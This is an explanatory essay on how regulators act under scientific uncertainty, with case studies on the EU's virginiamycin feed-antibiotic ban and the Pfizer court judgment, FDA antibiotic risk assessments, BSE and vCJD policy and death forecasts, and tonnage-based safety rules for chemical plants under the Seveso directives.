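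Finally, the judges left politicians to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Officials may consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm would be. Courts will intervene only if officials make an obvious error, abuse their powers or clearly exceed them. Segnana approved, since whether a society should accept an uncertain risk is not a scientific question.

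The burden of proof stayed with the public authorities, but the judges lightened it. The Council had to show that its risk assessment was as thorough as possible and provided an objective basis for concluding that there was a risk. Under the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, Pfizer would have had to prove virginiamycin safe.

Pfizer also argued that the harm would be small even if resistance spread. It said that Danish doctors were treating these infections successfully with other drugs, that new antibiotics were coming, and that the bacteria threatened only patients with weak immune systems. The judges replied that the EU had to consider all its countries, that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from, and that the sickest patients deserve protection too. They also called resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon".

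SCAN and the Council agreed on most of the facts, so their disagreement depends largely on whether resistance can be reversed. SCAN thought it was safe to wait because monitoring would detect a rise in resistance. But if resistance can't be reversed, monitoring would detect it only after doctors had already lost the drug as a treatment.

The judgment's weakness is that a risk nobody can rule out is hard to distinguish from a merely hypothetical one, since someone can nearly always imagine a way for a product to do harm. Virginiamycin differed from a hypothetical risk because there was evidence for individual steps in the mechanism. Farm use selected resistant bacteria, the same gene turned up in animals and patients, and it could move between bacteria in a living gut. The evidence did not show how often the full sequence occurred.

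On the same day, the Court of First Instance went further in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, an antibiotic on which SCAN had given no opinion before the ban. According to the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the Council could rely on what scientists knew about similar antibiotics and exclude every feed additive that doctors also used. An authority can therefore restrict a product based on evidence about its class.

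### Provisional measures in EU and trade law

The Commission had published guidance on the precautionary principle in February 2000, over a year after the ban. The Court of First Instance applied the guidance anyway, because the judges thought it described the law as it already stood in 1998. In the guidance, the Commission committed itself to measures that were proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones. It also promised to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review measures as the science developed, and decide who should produce the missing evidence.

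EU food law now contains a similar rule. If an assessment finds possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002 lets authorities take provisional measures while they wait for better information. The measures must restrict trade no more than necessary for the level of protection the EU has chosen, and the authorities must review them "within a reasonable period of time". The length of that period depends on the risk and the kind of evidence needed, so the measures have no fixed expiry date.

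World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also allow precautionary measures. The agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) lets each member choose its own level of protection, but normally requires a risk assessment so that countries cannot use imaginary health risks to keep out foreign food. Where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally on the information it has, provided that it seeks more and reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

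WTO judges have read that exception narrowly. In a 2003 dispute over Japanese restrictions on American apples, they held that Article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment, not when scientists can carry out an assessment but remain unsure of the answer. Virginiamycin seems to fit the exception fairly well, since SCAN itself thought the available data did not allow a full assessment.

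These rules all treat precaution as temporary, but the virginiamycin ban was never lifted. In 1999 a broader EU scientific committee recommended phasing out growth promoters related to human medicines. In 2003 the EU passed a law banning all remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006, including some that doctors did not use. The interim measure became permanent although no one had produced the figure for transfer that SCAN had asked for.

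### How later courts applied the test

Authorities have lost cases under these rules, usually because they skipped a step or lacked new evidence. In November 2002 the Court of First Instance (2002) annulled the Commission's decisions to withdraw several slimming drugs that had been on the market for many years, partly because the Commission lacked the power to make those decisions. The judges added that precaution did not justify withdrawing an authorised medicine unless new data supported the doubts about it. The experts had changed their view of how effective a slimming drug should be, but they had no new findings about these drugs.

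Two pesticide judgments from May 2018 show how much procedure matters. The Commission had restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides after the EU's food safety agency identified risks to bees and gaps in the data. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions and lost, and Bayer lost again on appeal in 2021. But on the day it ruled against the two companies, the same court struck down most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not examined what they would cost compared with doing nothing. The Commission had promised to do this in its 2000 guidance.

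Legislators can also set a higher evidence threshold than the one in *Pfizer*. Italy banned a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised, and prosecuted a farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, for planting it. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the emergency clause Italy had used required a serious risk to be "evident", and that Italy could not use the general precautionary principle to avoid that requirement.

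### The FDA's draft assessment

The FDA began assessing virginiamycin in 2000, after approving Synercid. By then American farmers had been using virginiamycin for about 25 years, mainly in chickens. Claycamp and Hooberman wanted to know a person's annual risk of having a streptogramin-resistant *E. faecium* infection that came from farm use and might make Synercid fail.

They used hospital data to make three estimates of how many people had resistant infections, one based on bloodstream infections in intensive care, one on the amount of Synercid that doctors used, and one on national statistics on blood poisoning. But they could not tell in how many of those infections the resistance came from food, and they took no position on whether farm use contributed at all. Resistant bacteria from animals and from patients differed in how much of the drug they could withstand and in which known resistance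 genes they carried, and scientists did not fully understand the genetics.

So they left the unknown factor as an assumption. If *T* is a person's yearly chance of a resistant infection from any source, and *a* is the share of that risk that comes through food, then

risk from farm use = *a* × *T*

They worked out the answer for *a* = 10% and for *a* = 100%:

| Assumed share from food (*a*) | Chances in 100 million a year, general population | Chances in 100 million a year, people in hospital |
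|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 to 14 | 6 to 120 |
| 100% | 7 to 140 | 60 to 1,200 |

For the US population of about 290 million at the time, the 10% row corresponds to roughly 2 to 40 infections a year and the 100% row to roughly 20 to 400. Nobody had measured the 10% figure. If *a* were 1%, the range would be 0.2 to 4 infections a year, and the data did not rule out zero.

The 100% row is more informative because it assumes that all of the resistance comes from farms, which gives an upper limit. If the estimates of *T* were right, virginiamycin was causing at most a few hundred such infections a year. A regulator can sometimes estimate the maximum size of a harm in this way without knowing how often its mechanism operates.

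But this ceiling applies only to the conditions of the time, because *T* depends on how many patients get these infections and how often the bacteria resist Synercid, and both could change. Denmark's argument in 1998 was about future patients, so the American calculation could not refute it.

Fourteen people and organisations commented on the draft. In a November notice, the FDA (2005) reported that the comments included alternative assumptions but no data that would fill the critical gaps. It left the draft unrevised, promised to monitor the use of Synercid and return to the question when better data appeared, and let farmers keep using virginiamycin.

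### Enrofloxacin and the burden of proof

Less than two months earlier, the FDA had forced a different antibiotic, Bayer's enrofloxacin, off the poultry market. Farmers put it in the drinking water of whole flocks to treat sick birds. Enrofloxacin is a fluoroquinolone, a class of antibiotics that doctors used against severe food poisoning. The case concerned *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that is common on chicken and often makes people ill.

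Under US law, the FDA can withdraw an approved animal drug only if it first produces new evidence that raises serious questions about the drug's safety. The company must then prove that the drug is safe, or it loses the approval. This rule is harder on the company than the *Pfizer* test, under which the authorities must still show an objective basis for concluding that there is a risk.

The FDA had far better evidence on enrofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, than on virginiamycin. *Campylobacter* from chicken causes illness within days, so it is much easier to trace than a resistance gene that may stay in someone's gut for years. In Minnesota, the share of human *Campylobacter* samples resistant to fluoroquinolones rose from 1.3% in 1992 to 10.2% in 1998, although foreign travel accounted for much of the rise. The FDA estimated that in 1999 about 9,000 Americans caught resistant *Campylobacter*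 from chicken and took a fluoroquinolone for it. Most would have recovered anyway, but the harm was clearly happening and the FDA could estimate how often.

Even so, withdrawal took almost five years from the FDA's proposal in October 2000. Abbott, which made a similar poultry drug, did not contest the withdrawal of its approval, but Bayer demanded a formal hearing. A judge ruled against Bayer in 2004, the FDA commissioner confirmed the decision in July 2005, and it took effect that September. Bayer could sell the drug until then. The EU banned virginiamycin less than a year after Denmark's notice, and the ban stayed in force while Pfizer challenged it in court.

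Delay does not always hurt the side with the burden of proof. Under the American rule, the manufacturer bears that burden once a case begins, but the FDA has to start the case and see it through. The FDA never opened one against virginiamycin, so the manufacturer never had to meet that burden.

### Resistance after the European ban

Danish monitoring provides the best evidence of how the ban affected bacteria on farms. As farmers used more virginiamycin in the mid-1990s, the proportion of *E. faecium* samples from broiler chickens that were resistant to it rose from 27% in 1995 to 66% in 1997. After the ban, it fell to 34% by 2000. This pattern strongly suggests that virginiamycin in feed was driving resistance in chickens. The fall also counts against the court's claim that resistance is virtually irreversible, at least on farms. If resistance can halve in three years, waiting for more evidence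 is less dangerous than the judges thought.

Resistance does not always fall so easily. Denmark banned avoparcin, a feed antibiotic related to vancomycin, in 1995. Vancomycin resistance soon dropped in chickens, but in pigs it stayed at about 20% of *E. faecium* samples until farmers cut back on tylosin, an unrelated drug. The pigs' bacteria carried resistance to both drugs on the same piece of DNA, so tylosin kept selecting for both. Banning one antibiotic may therefore achieve little while farmers still use another, which is a reason to restrict several together, as the Council did.

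Benefits to patients are much harder to find. An expert panel that reviewed the Danish bans for the World Health Organization found that they had greatly reduced resistance in farm animals. But infections that were hard to treat because of this resistance had been rare in Denmark before and after the bans.

Critics argue that the ban also did harm, and for only this small benefit. More newly weaned piglets had diarrhoea, and Danish farmers' use of antibiotics to treat sick animals rose from 48 tonnes in 1996 to about 94 tonnes in 2001. Many of these drugs mattered more to human medicine than virginiamycin did. The risk analysts Cox and Popken estimated in 2004 that an American ban on virginiamycin in chickens would prevent about two treatment failures and less than one death over five years. New drugs also arrived, as Pfizer had predicted. The FDA approved linezolid for vancomycin-resistant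 infections in 2000, and doctors came to rely on it far more than on Synercid.

The figures on antibiotic use look worse than they are because they start from 1996, when Danish vets were prescribing unusually little. The government had just limited the profit vets could make from selling medicines. In 1994 farmers used about 90 tonnes of antibiotics for treatment, close to the 2001 level, and about 116 tonnes to promote growth. Total use therefore fell by more than half between 1994 and 2001. The panel put the cost to pig farmers at about one euro per pig, or 1% of production costs. It found no net cost for poultry farmers, who saved as much on additives as they lost in growth.

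Defenders of the ban also reply that its purpose was to keep a drug in reserve, which is worth doing even if nobody ends up needing the drug. That is a reasonable argument for a cheap measure, but it would be a weak one if the ban had doubled the price of meat. It also does not show that virginiamycin ever harmed many patients, and on the evidence so far it probably did not.

The United States eventually restricted virginiamycin without settling the question. In 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion and to put their remaining uses in feed and water under veterinary control. The companies agreed, so the agency avoided a separate hearing for each drug. The changes took full effect in January 2017, and sales of these antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017. Farmers can still give virginiamycin to healthy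 animals to prevent disease, but they now need a vet's authorisation.

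## BSE: acting on a disease whose spread to people was uncertain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through animal feed and killed people, whereas nobody has shown that virginiamycin in feed killed a patient. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), has caused 178 deaths in the UK, according to the official count in NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025). For almost ten years after vets discovered BSE in cattle, the British government could describe how the disease might reach people but had no good evidence that it had done so.

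### How BSE spread

BSE is caused by prions, misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold. The misfolded copies slowly build up in the brain and destroy it. Prions contain no genes and survive ordinary cooking.

British vets identified BSE in November 1986. At the time, companies cooked the remains of slaughtered animals into meat and bone meal, which farmers fed to cattle as a source of protein. One infected cow could therefore infect many others, whose remains went back into the feed. Scientists still debate whether the first infection came from sheep or from cattle.

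An infected cow takes about five years on average to fall ill, but farmers send most cattle to slaughter at two to two and a half. *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002) estimated that only about one infected animal in five became a confirmed case, and that about 750,000 infected cattle entered the British food supply between 1980 and 1996. Nearly all of them would have looked healthy.

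Scientists had two precedents for what might happen to people who ate cattle with BSE. Kuru, a fatal brain disease of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, spread when families ate their dead relatives, so people can catch a prion disease from food. But British sheep had had another prion disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries, and nobody had found a person who caught it from eating lamb.

### What the government knew and assumed, 1988 to 1996

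In July 1988 the government banned feed made from cattle and sheep remains for cattle and other ruminants. Its vets had traced the cases and found that meat and bone meal was the only plausible common source. The government assumed that a cow would have to eat a substantial amount to become infected, so it let companies keep making pig and poultry feed from the same remains in the same mills. But much less than a gram of infected material can infect a cow. Traces left in the machinery got into cattle feed, and more than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed BSE.

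The government had also asked a small working party under the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to consider the danger to people. In its report, published in February 1989, the working party judged the risk "remote" and thought cattle would probably not pass the disease on. It knew that BSE resembled scrapie and that nobody had found a human case, and it assumed that BSE would behave like scrapie in other ways too. It also expected no more than about 20,000 cases in cattle, but Britain had confirmed over 177,000 by the start of 2001.

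But Southwood's working party also warned in its report that the implications would be extremely serious if its judgment was wrong, and that complete reassurance might take a decade or more. Stirling classifies BSE as a case of ignorance. That describes the first outbreak in cattle well, but it fits the danger to people less well, because the working party had considered that danger and thought it unlikely.

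Southwood recommended keeping visibly sick cattle out of food. For infected cattle that looked healthy, he advised only keeping their offal out of baby food. In November 1989 the government went further and banned the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle over six months old from all human food. Experiments on sheep with scrapie had shown that these tissues were the most infectious. The government assumed that the same was true of cattle, and that slaughterhouses would remove the tissues completely. The evidence for the ban was stronger than conjecture but was not proof, which is roughly the standard EU judges later set in the virginiamycin case.

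In May 1990 vets announced that a Siamese cat had died of a brain disease similar to BSE, probably caught from its food. Cats do not catch scrapie naturally, so the case suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. That same month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare brain disease that mostly affects people over 60. These patients were unusually young. The government's advisers thought exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban was the most likely explanation, but they had no direct proof. Robert Will, who led the team that found the cases, told Prospect in *John Gummer feeding his daughter a burger became the iconic image* that at the time they "couldn't be absolutely sure" of the link. Laboratory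 studies the following year showed that BSE and the new disease came from the same strain of prion.

### The Phillips Inquiry

A public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, spent 30 months on the affair and published 16 volumes in October 2000. It found that ministers and officials had not lied, because they believed what they told the public. It also found that most of the measures were sensible, but criticised the government for introducing some of them slowly and enforcing them badly.

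Phillips connected the poor enforcement to the reassurance. Officials had told everyone that beef was safe, and many of them privately saw the offal ban as an extra precaution against something that would not happen. The Independent quoted the report: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had heard the same message and had little reason to think that a scrap of spinal cord mattered. In 1995 government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat. Until December of that year, companies could also strip the last meat from cattle backbones by machine, a process that could carry bits of spinal cord into cheap meat products.

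According to Driver's *BSE* (2000), Phillips concluded that feed companies had deliberately broken the feed rules and that this infected thousands more animals. He said the biggest single factor in the spread of the disease was the failure to realise how small an infectious dose could be. Inspectors had no practical way to detect such a small dose in a sack of feed.

Phillips recommended that the government take reasonable precautions even when a danger to people seems unlikely, and be open about what it doesn't know. He also thought advisory committees should not tone down a risk assessment to avoid alarming the public. Ministers had some reason to fear alarm, since farmers' livelihoods depended on people buying beef. But reassuring people only postponed the alarm until 1996, when the public felt betrayed, according to a Health Foundation summary.

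### Why an absence of cases proved so little

For years the government could truthfully say that nobody was known to have caught BSE. A simple calculation shows how little that meant. Suppose *N* people catch a disease on the same day that will eventually kill them all, and *F*(*t*) is the share of them who fall ill within *t* years. Then

expected cases after *t* years = *N* × *F*(*t*)

*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) found that the British deaths fit an average incubation period of about 12 years, with a standard deviation of 3.4 years. On that distribution, about 30% of victims fall ill within ten years, but only about one in 800 within five. By the rule of three, five years without a case would therefore have ruled out only a total above about 2,500 eventual deaths. Fewer than one in a million fall ill within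 three years, so three years without a case would have been almost no evidence about the eventual number of deaths.

Nobody had this curve in 1989, but kuru had already shown that prion diseases can take decades to appear. The Fore stopped eating their dead in the 1950s, and the last known kuru victim died in 2009.

A long incubation period also makes it dangerous to wait for the first victim before acting. The EU's scientific advisers had been willing to delay action on virginiamycin because they expected monitoring to catch a rise in resistance. Britain had monitored Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease since 1990, and Will thinks his team identified the new form as promptly as anyone could have. By then people had eaten nearly all of the 750,000 infected cattle.

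### From a handful of deaths to over a million

Once the first cases had appeared, epidemiologists tried to work out how many would follow. Roy Anderson, whose team made the best-known forecasts, told Prospect that they did not know how infectious the meat was or how long people took to fall ill after eating it.

These unknowns are hard to separate. By the end of 1997, 23 people had died. If a tenth of the eventual victims had died by then, the total would be 230. If the incubation period was so long that only one victim in 50,000 had died, the total would be more than a million. Both possibilities fitted the early deaths, and only counting deaths for more years could distinguish them.

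The table shows how the team's forecasts changed as the number of recorded deaths grew. The later figures come from a 2003 paper by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*. The last column uses the official count.

| Data used | Forecast | Recorded so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths to end of 1997 | Very few to over 1 million in total | 178 in total |
| Deaths to end of 1999 | 63 to 136,000 in total | 178 in total |
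| Deaths to end of 2000 | Up to about 50,000 more | 94 more |
| Deaths to end of 2001 | Up to about 7,000 more | 74 more |
| Deaths to end of 2002 | 40 more (9 to 540) | 57 more |
| Deaths to end of 2002 and an early appendix survey | 100 more (10 to 2,600) | 57 more |

The forecasts covered only people who were infected through food and had the genotype found in every patient tested by then. Three of the 178 caught the disease from blood transfusions rather than food, according to NCJDRSU's *Variant CJD Cases Worldwide* (2025).

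All of these ranges contained the eventual death toll, but the early ones were too wide to guide a decision. From a range of 63 to 136,000 deaths, a minister could not tell whether the disease would kill fewer people than falls from ladders or become Britain's worst epidemic since 1918. The upper limit fell below 1,000 only after annual deaths had peaked at 28 in 2000 and declined for two years.

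Other teams used different assumptions. *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic* (d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith, 2001) found that between a few hundred and several million people might be infected, but predicted that at most several thousand would fall ill. If millions were infected, the small number of early cases meant that the average incubation period must be longer than a human life, so most of those infected would die of something else first.

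The closest early forecast was about 205 deaths in total, with a 95% chance of no more than 403, according to Innovations Report's *BSE's epidemic proportions*. It assumed that children under 15 were most susceptible and that the incubation period was about 17 years. Simon Cousens, who worked on the higher forecast, was surprised that anyone could be so certain. His doubt was reasonable even though the forecast turned out well, because its narrow range depended on assumptions that the data could not yet confirm.

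More data did not always make forecasts more reliable. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2010 paper that predicted 390 further cases, with a 95% range of 84 to 3,000. The prediction was based on the assumption that many people carried the infection without symptoms and would pass it on. Seven people have died since the end of that year, the last of them in 2016.

### One in 2,000 appendixes

That assumption about silent carriers came from surveys of stored tissue. In vCJD, abnormal prion protein builds up in the appendix and tonsils, sometimes years before symptoms appear, and hospitals keep samples of the appendixes they remove. Gill, Spencer and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalent abnormal prion protein in human appendixes after bovine spongiform encephalopathy epizootic*, tested 32,441 samples from people born between 1941 and 1985 and found the abnormal protein in 16, about one in 2,000.

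The positive samples correspond to 493 per million people, with a 95% range of 282 to 801. The 178 deaths amount to about 3 per million of the population at the time. If every positive sample came from a person infected with BSE, there were more than 100 infections for each death.

Genes explain part of the gap. Every genotyped patient with a definite diagnosis, except the patient who died in 2016, inherited the same version of the prion protein gene from both parents. About 40% of people of European ancestry have this genotype, called MM. People with other genotypes may become infected but take 30 years or more to fall ill, and many will die of something else first.

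Some infected people may also never fall ill, however long they live. In animal experiments, prions often cross into a new species without making the animals sick, and those animals can still infect others. Doctors have found two people who caught the infection from blood transfusions but had no symptoms of vCJD.

Many of the positive appendixes may also have had nothing to do with BSE. To check this, Gill, Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices*, tested a control group they thought had had little exposure to BSE, because their appendixes were removed before 1980 or they were born in 1996 or later. The researchers expected to find almost no abnormal protein, but found it in 7 of 29,516 samples, or about one in 4,200. The difference between this rate and the earlier one could be due to chance.

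Either people were eating BSE-infected material before 1980 and after 1996, or some of the abnormal protein has another cause. All seven positive samples came from appendixes removed in 1977–1979 or from people born in 1996–2000, close to the years of known exposure. This would fit a longer period of exposure, but with so few samples it could easily be chance. Until this is settled, one in 2,000 is a poor estimate of how many people BSE infected, and an even worse estimate of how many it will kill. Roberts and colleagues put the chance of no further cases at 48% and expect 2.7 on average, with only about 65 even in their pessimistic scenario.

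### Were the measures worth their cost?

After March 1996 the British government barred cattle over 30 months old from the food supply, because older animals were more likely to be in the late, most infectious stage of the disease. It bought and destroyed more than 4 million of these cattle. The EU banned exports of British beef, a trade worth about half a billion pounds a year, and began to relax the ban only in 1998, when it allowed exports to resume from certified herds in Northern Ireland. By 2002 BSE had cost the government nearly £4 billion, mostly for buying and destroying cattle. Part of this was compensation, which moved money from taxpayers to farmers and was not a loss to the country as a whole.

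With hindsight, the cull was far too expensive for the deaths it prevented. The government valued preventing a road death at about £1.1 million in 2000, so the cull would have had to save about 3,600 lives to justify its £4 billion cost. People ate 750,000 infected cattle, which caused 175 deaths, or one for every 4,300 animals. At that rate, the cull would have had to keep more than 15 million infected cattle out of food, but Britain had fewer than 10 million cattle in total. Older cattle were more dangerous than the average infected animal, but even if they were ten times as dangerous, the cull would have had to remove 1.5 million infected ones.

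Ministers in 1996 could not have known that ratio. If 136,000 people were going to die, that would be one death for every five or six infected cattle, and keeping about 20,000 infected animals out of food would have justified the whole bill. That number was realistic, because Britain confirmed more than 15,000 further cases of BSE after the announcement, and each confirmed case implied several more infected animals. The cull was therefore a defensible gamble given what ministers knew. It also had a commercial purpose, since shoppers had stopped buying beef and the government needed to regain their confidence and the EU's.

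Exported British beef probably killed people. France has had 29 cases of variant CJD, and only one of the patients had lived in the UK for more than six months during the years of exposure. Ghani and colleagues estimated that about 7,300 French cattle caught BSE. At the British rate of deaths per infected animal, those cattle would account for only about two deaths. But most of the dangerous exports had left Britain before the ban.

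The argument that precaution kept the toll low is much stronger for the 1989 offal ban. It removed the most infectious tissues from the food supply when people were still eating very large numbers of infected cattle, and it cost far less than the cull. The number of infected cattle eaten probably peaked in about 1991, so with a 12-year incubation period and no ban, deaths should have peaked in about 2003. They peaked in 2000, which suggests that the ban prevented many later infections. This is weak evidence, because researchers inferred the 12 years partly from the dates of the deaths. Ghani's team let the ban's effectiveness take any value from 0 to 100% in their model, so the number of lives it saved is unknown. A natural barrier that makes it hard for cattle prions to infect people may have done more than the ban to keep the toll low.

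Blood filtering was a clearer success. In 1999 the UK began removing white blood cells from all donated blood in case they carried vCJD, about four years before doctors identified the first patient infected by a transfusion. All three people who died after catching vCJD this way had received unfiltered blood, and investigators have traced no cases to blood donated since filtering began. Roberts and colleagues want to keep the filtering but suggest reviewing other precautions, such as disposable instruments for some operations.

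## Chemical plants: duties set by the quantity stored

Epidemiologists could eventually forecast vCJD because they could count deaths every year. A chemical plant may run for decades without a serious accident and then have one that kills everybody in the control room, so its record is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. Since 1982 European law has therefore based a site's safety duties on how many tonnes of dangerous material it holds.

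### Flixborough and Seveso

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through a row of six reactors. In March 1974 workers found a crack in the fifth reactor, removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. Nobody did proper stress calculations for the pipe, and the only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe gave way on Saturday 1 June. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane boiled out and formed a cloud, which exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. On a weekday, hundreds more people would have been on the site. The company was licensed to store about 39,000 litres of flammable liquid but was holding nearly 2 million.

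On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a factory near Seveso, north of Milan. Workers had stopped a batch of trichlorophenol, used to make weedkillers, partway through and gone home for the weekend. The mixture kept heating up until a safety disc burst, releasing a cloud containing TCDD, a very toxic dioxin. Nobody died at the time, but nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a disfiguring skin disease, and officials had tens of thousands of animals slaughtered. The authorities took more than two weeks to begin evacuating residents.

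Engineers already understood how flammable vapour explodes, and trichlorophenol reactors elsewhere had run out of control before. But nobody had statistics on temporary pipes like the one at Flixborough, which failed after about two months. Even now, the frequency of major accidents is known only for the industry as a whole. The EU has about 12,000 sites under its major-accident law and roughly 30 major accidents a year, or one per site every 400 years. A badly run site could have a hundred times the average accident rate and still quite possibly go several years without a major accident.

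### Tonnes in place of frequency

The EU's current law is the Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU), which followed directives of 1982 and 1996. Its Annex I lists dangerous substances and categories of substance, usually with two threshold quantities for each. A site that holds at least the first quantity is "lower-tier", and one that holds at least the second is "upper-tier".

| Substance | Lower-tier limit (tonnes) | Upper-tier limit (tonnes) |
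|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Petrol | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The limits roughly rank substances by how much harm a tonne of each could do. TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso, has a single limit of one kilogram. A company must count the largest quantity present or likely to be present at any one time, so it can't escape the directive by storing less on inspection days.

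A lower-tier operator must notify the authorities of what it holds and write a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out its safety aims and how it will manage the hazards. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report, review it at least every five years, write an internal emergency plan, and give the local authorities the information they need to plan for an accident that spreads beyond the site. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. For both tiers, governments must also use land-use planning to control where new plants go and what people may build near existing ones.

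The safety report is a form of safety case, which is an operator's documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in its setting. The operator must describe the possible major accidents and either their probability or the conditions under which they would occur. An operator with no usable failure rate can therefore comply by explaining how each accident would happen and what prevents it. The operator bears the burden of proof and must be able to show inspectors at any time that it has taken all necessary measures.

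The directive also makes it difficult to remove a substance from the list. The European Commission can propose an exclusion if it is impossible in practice for the substance to cause a major accident, even under reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions, and a long record without accidents would not be enough to show this.

Tonnage is a very practical measure because an inspector can check it. It is an action threshold, like a blood-alcohol limit, and some AI laws now use the computing power needed to train a model in a similar way. But tonnage measures only how much could go wrong, so a site with 24 tonnes of chlorine beside a school is subject to fewer duties than one with 26 tonnes in a desert.

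### The addition rule

Without a further rule, a company could hold a little less than the limit of many substances and have no duties at all. Annex I prevents this by adding up fractions. If a site holds quantities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, and the lower-tier limits are *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, the directive applies when

*q*₁/*L*₁ + *q*₂/*L*₂ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia. Each is below its lower-tier limit, but 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2, so the site is lower-tier. The same sum with the upper-tier limits is 6/25 + 30/200 = 0.39, so the site does not have to produce a safety report.

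The operator does the sum separately for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire and explosion, and dangers to the environment. A site with 0.2 tonnes of phosgene and 3 tonnes of hydrogen has two thirds of the limit for phosgene and three fifths of the limit for hydrogen. Phosgene is a poison and hydrogen is an explosion hazard, so the operator doesn't add the fractions, and the directive does not apply. The operator may ignore a stock of 2% of its limit or less if it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

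The rule treats half the limit of one toxic gas as equivalent to half the limit of another and assumes that danger rises in proportion to quantity, neither of which is exactly true. It also counts two half-sized tanks at opposite ends of a site as one full tank, although they are unlikely to fail together. These errors matter less than they would in a risk estimate, because the sum is only used to decide who has to do a proper analysis.

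### How far away the houses should be

The directive requires "appropriate safety distances" between hazardous sites and homes but leaves each country to work them out. There are two main methods.

The first starts from the consequences of a chosen accident. A planner might assume that the largest chlorine pipe breaks, calculate how the gas would spread, and keep houses out of the area where it would kill or permanently injure people. This calculation requires no failure rate, but the planner has to choose the accident, and a broken pipe gives a much shorter separation distance than a tank that bursts all at once. Planners usually reject the burst tank because they think it too unlikely, so they still make a judgment about frequency, often without writing it down.

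The second method calculates individual risk, the chance per year that an accident would kill a person who stayed at a given spot all the time without protection. For each possible accident, the planner multiplies its yearly frequency *f* by the chance *w* that the wind carries the gas towards that spot and the chance *d* that the gas would kill someone there, and adds up the results:

individual risk = Σ (*f* × *w* × *d*)

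The Netherlands allows no homes, schools or hospitals where the risk of being killed by an accident at a plant exceeds one in a million a year. The limit became binding in 2004, four years after a fireworks warehouse exploded in the middle of Enschede and killed 23 people.

Dutch guidance has long given standard failure rates for pressurised tanks. The rate is 5 in 10 million a year for a sudden burst and the same for a leak that empties the tank in ten minutes, or one in a million for the two combined. Suppose the wind blows from the chlorine tank towards a house 10% of the time, and the gas would then kill half the people there. The individual risk from these two accidents is 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 in 100 million a year. That is a twentieth of the Dutch limit of one in a million a year, so on these accidents alone the house can stay. A planner who used the burst tank as the reference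 accident would not allow the house.

The standard rates come from grouping many pressurised tanks together, and they are uncertain. In ASSURANCE, an EU-funded comparison, seven teams analysed the same ammonia site, and their frequencies for the same accidents differed by orders of magnitude. If the true rate for the chlorine tank were more than 20 times the standard one, the house would be over the limit. Individual risk also does not depend on how many people are exposed, so a cottage and a school for 500 children can have the same figure. Dutch authorities therefore have to consider separately the risk of killing many people at once, which has no fixed limit.

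### France after Toulouse

France mainly used the first method until 21 September 2001, when 300 to 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser plant on the edge of Toulouse. The explosion killed 31 people, injured about 2,500 and damaged tens of thousands of homes. The material had failed quality checks ("off-spec") and was stored loose in a warehouse. French courts eventually accepted that workers had brought a chlorine compound into contact with it, although the company disputed this.

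AZF was already an upper-tier site, with safety studies and planning zones. But the zones were based on other kinds of accident, chiefly releases of toxic gas, because experts regarded a detonation of stored nitrate as too unlikely to plan for. The zones also restricted only new building, and the city had been growing around the factory since the 1920s.

A French law of July 2003 made two changes. It required operators of hazardous sites to estimate the probability of each possible accident, as well as how severe it would be and how fast it would develop. It also required authorities to draw up plans for the areas around existing upper-tier sites. Under these plans, authorities can buy out the most exposed homes and require owners of others to strengthen their windows and walls. France has since adopted nearly 400 of them.

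The old system already used probability, since experts had left out the detonation as too unlikely without having to state or defend a figure. The new system, which responds to the explosion by relying more on probabilities, requires them to choose one of five frequency classes, each covering roughly a factor of ten, from more than once in 100 years to less than once in 100,000 years. An analyst can often justify a class when an exact rate would be guesswork.

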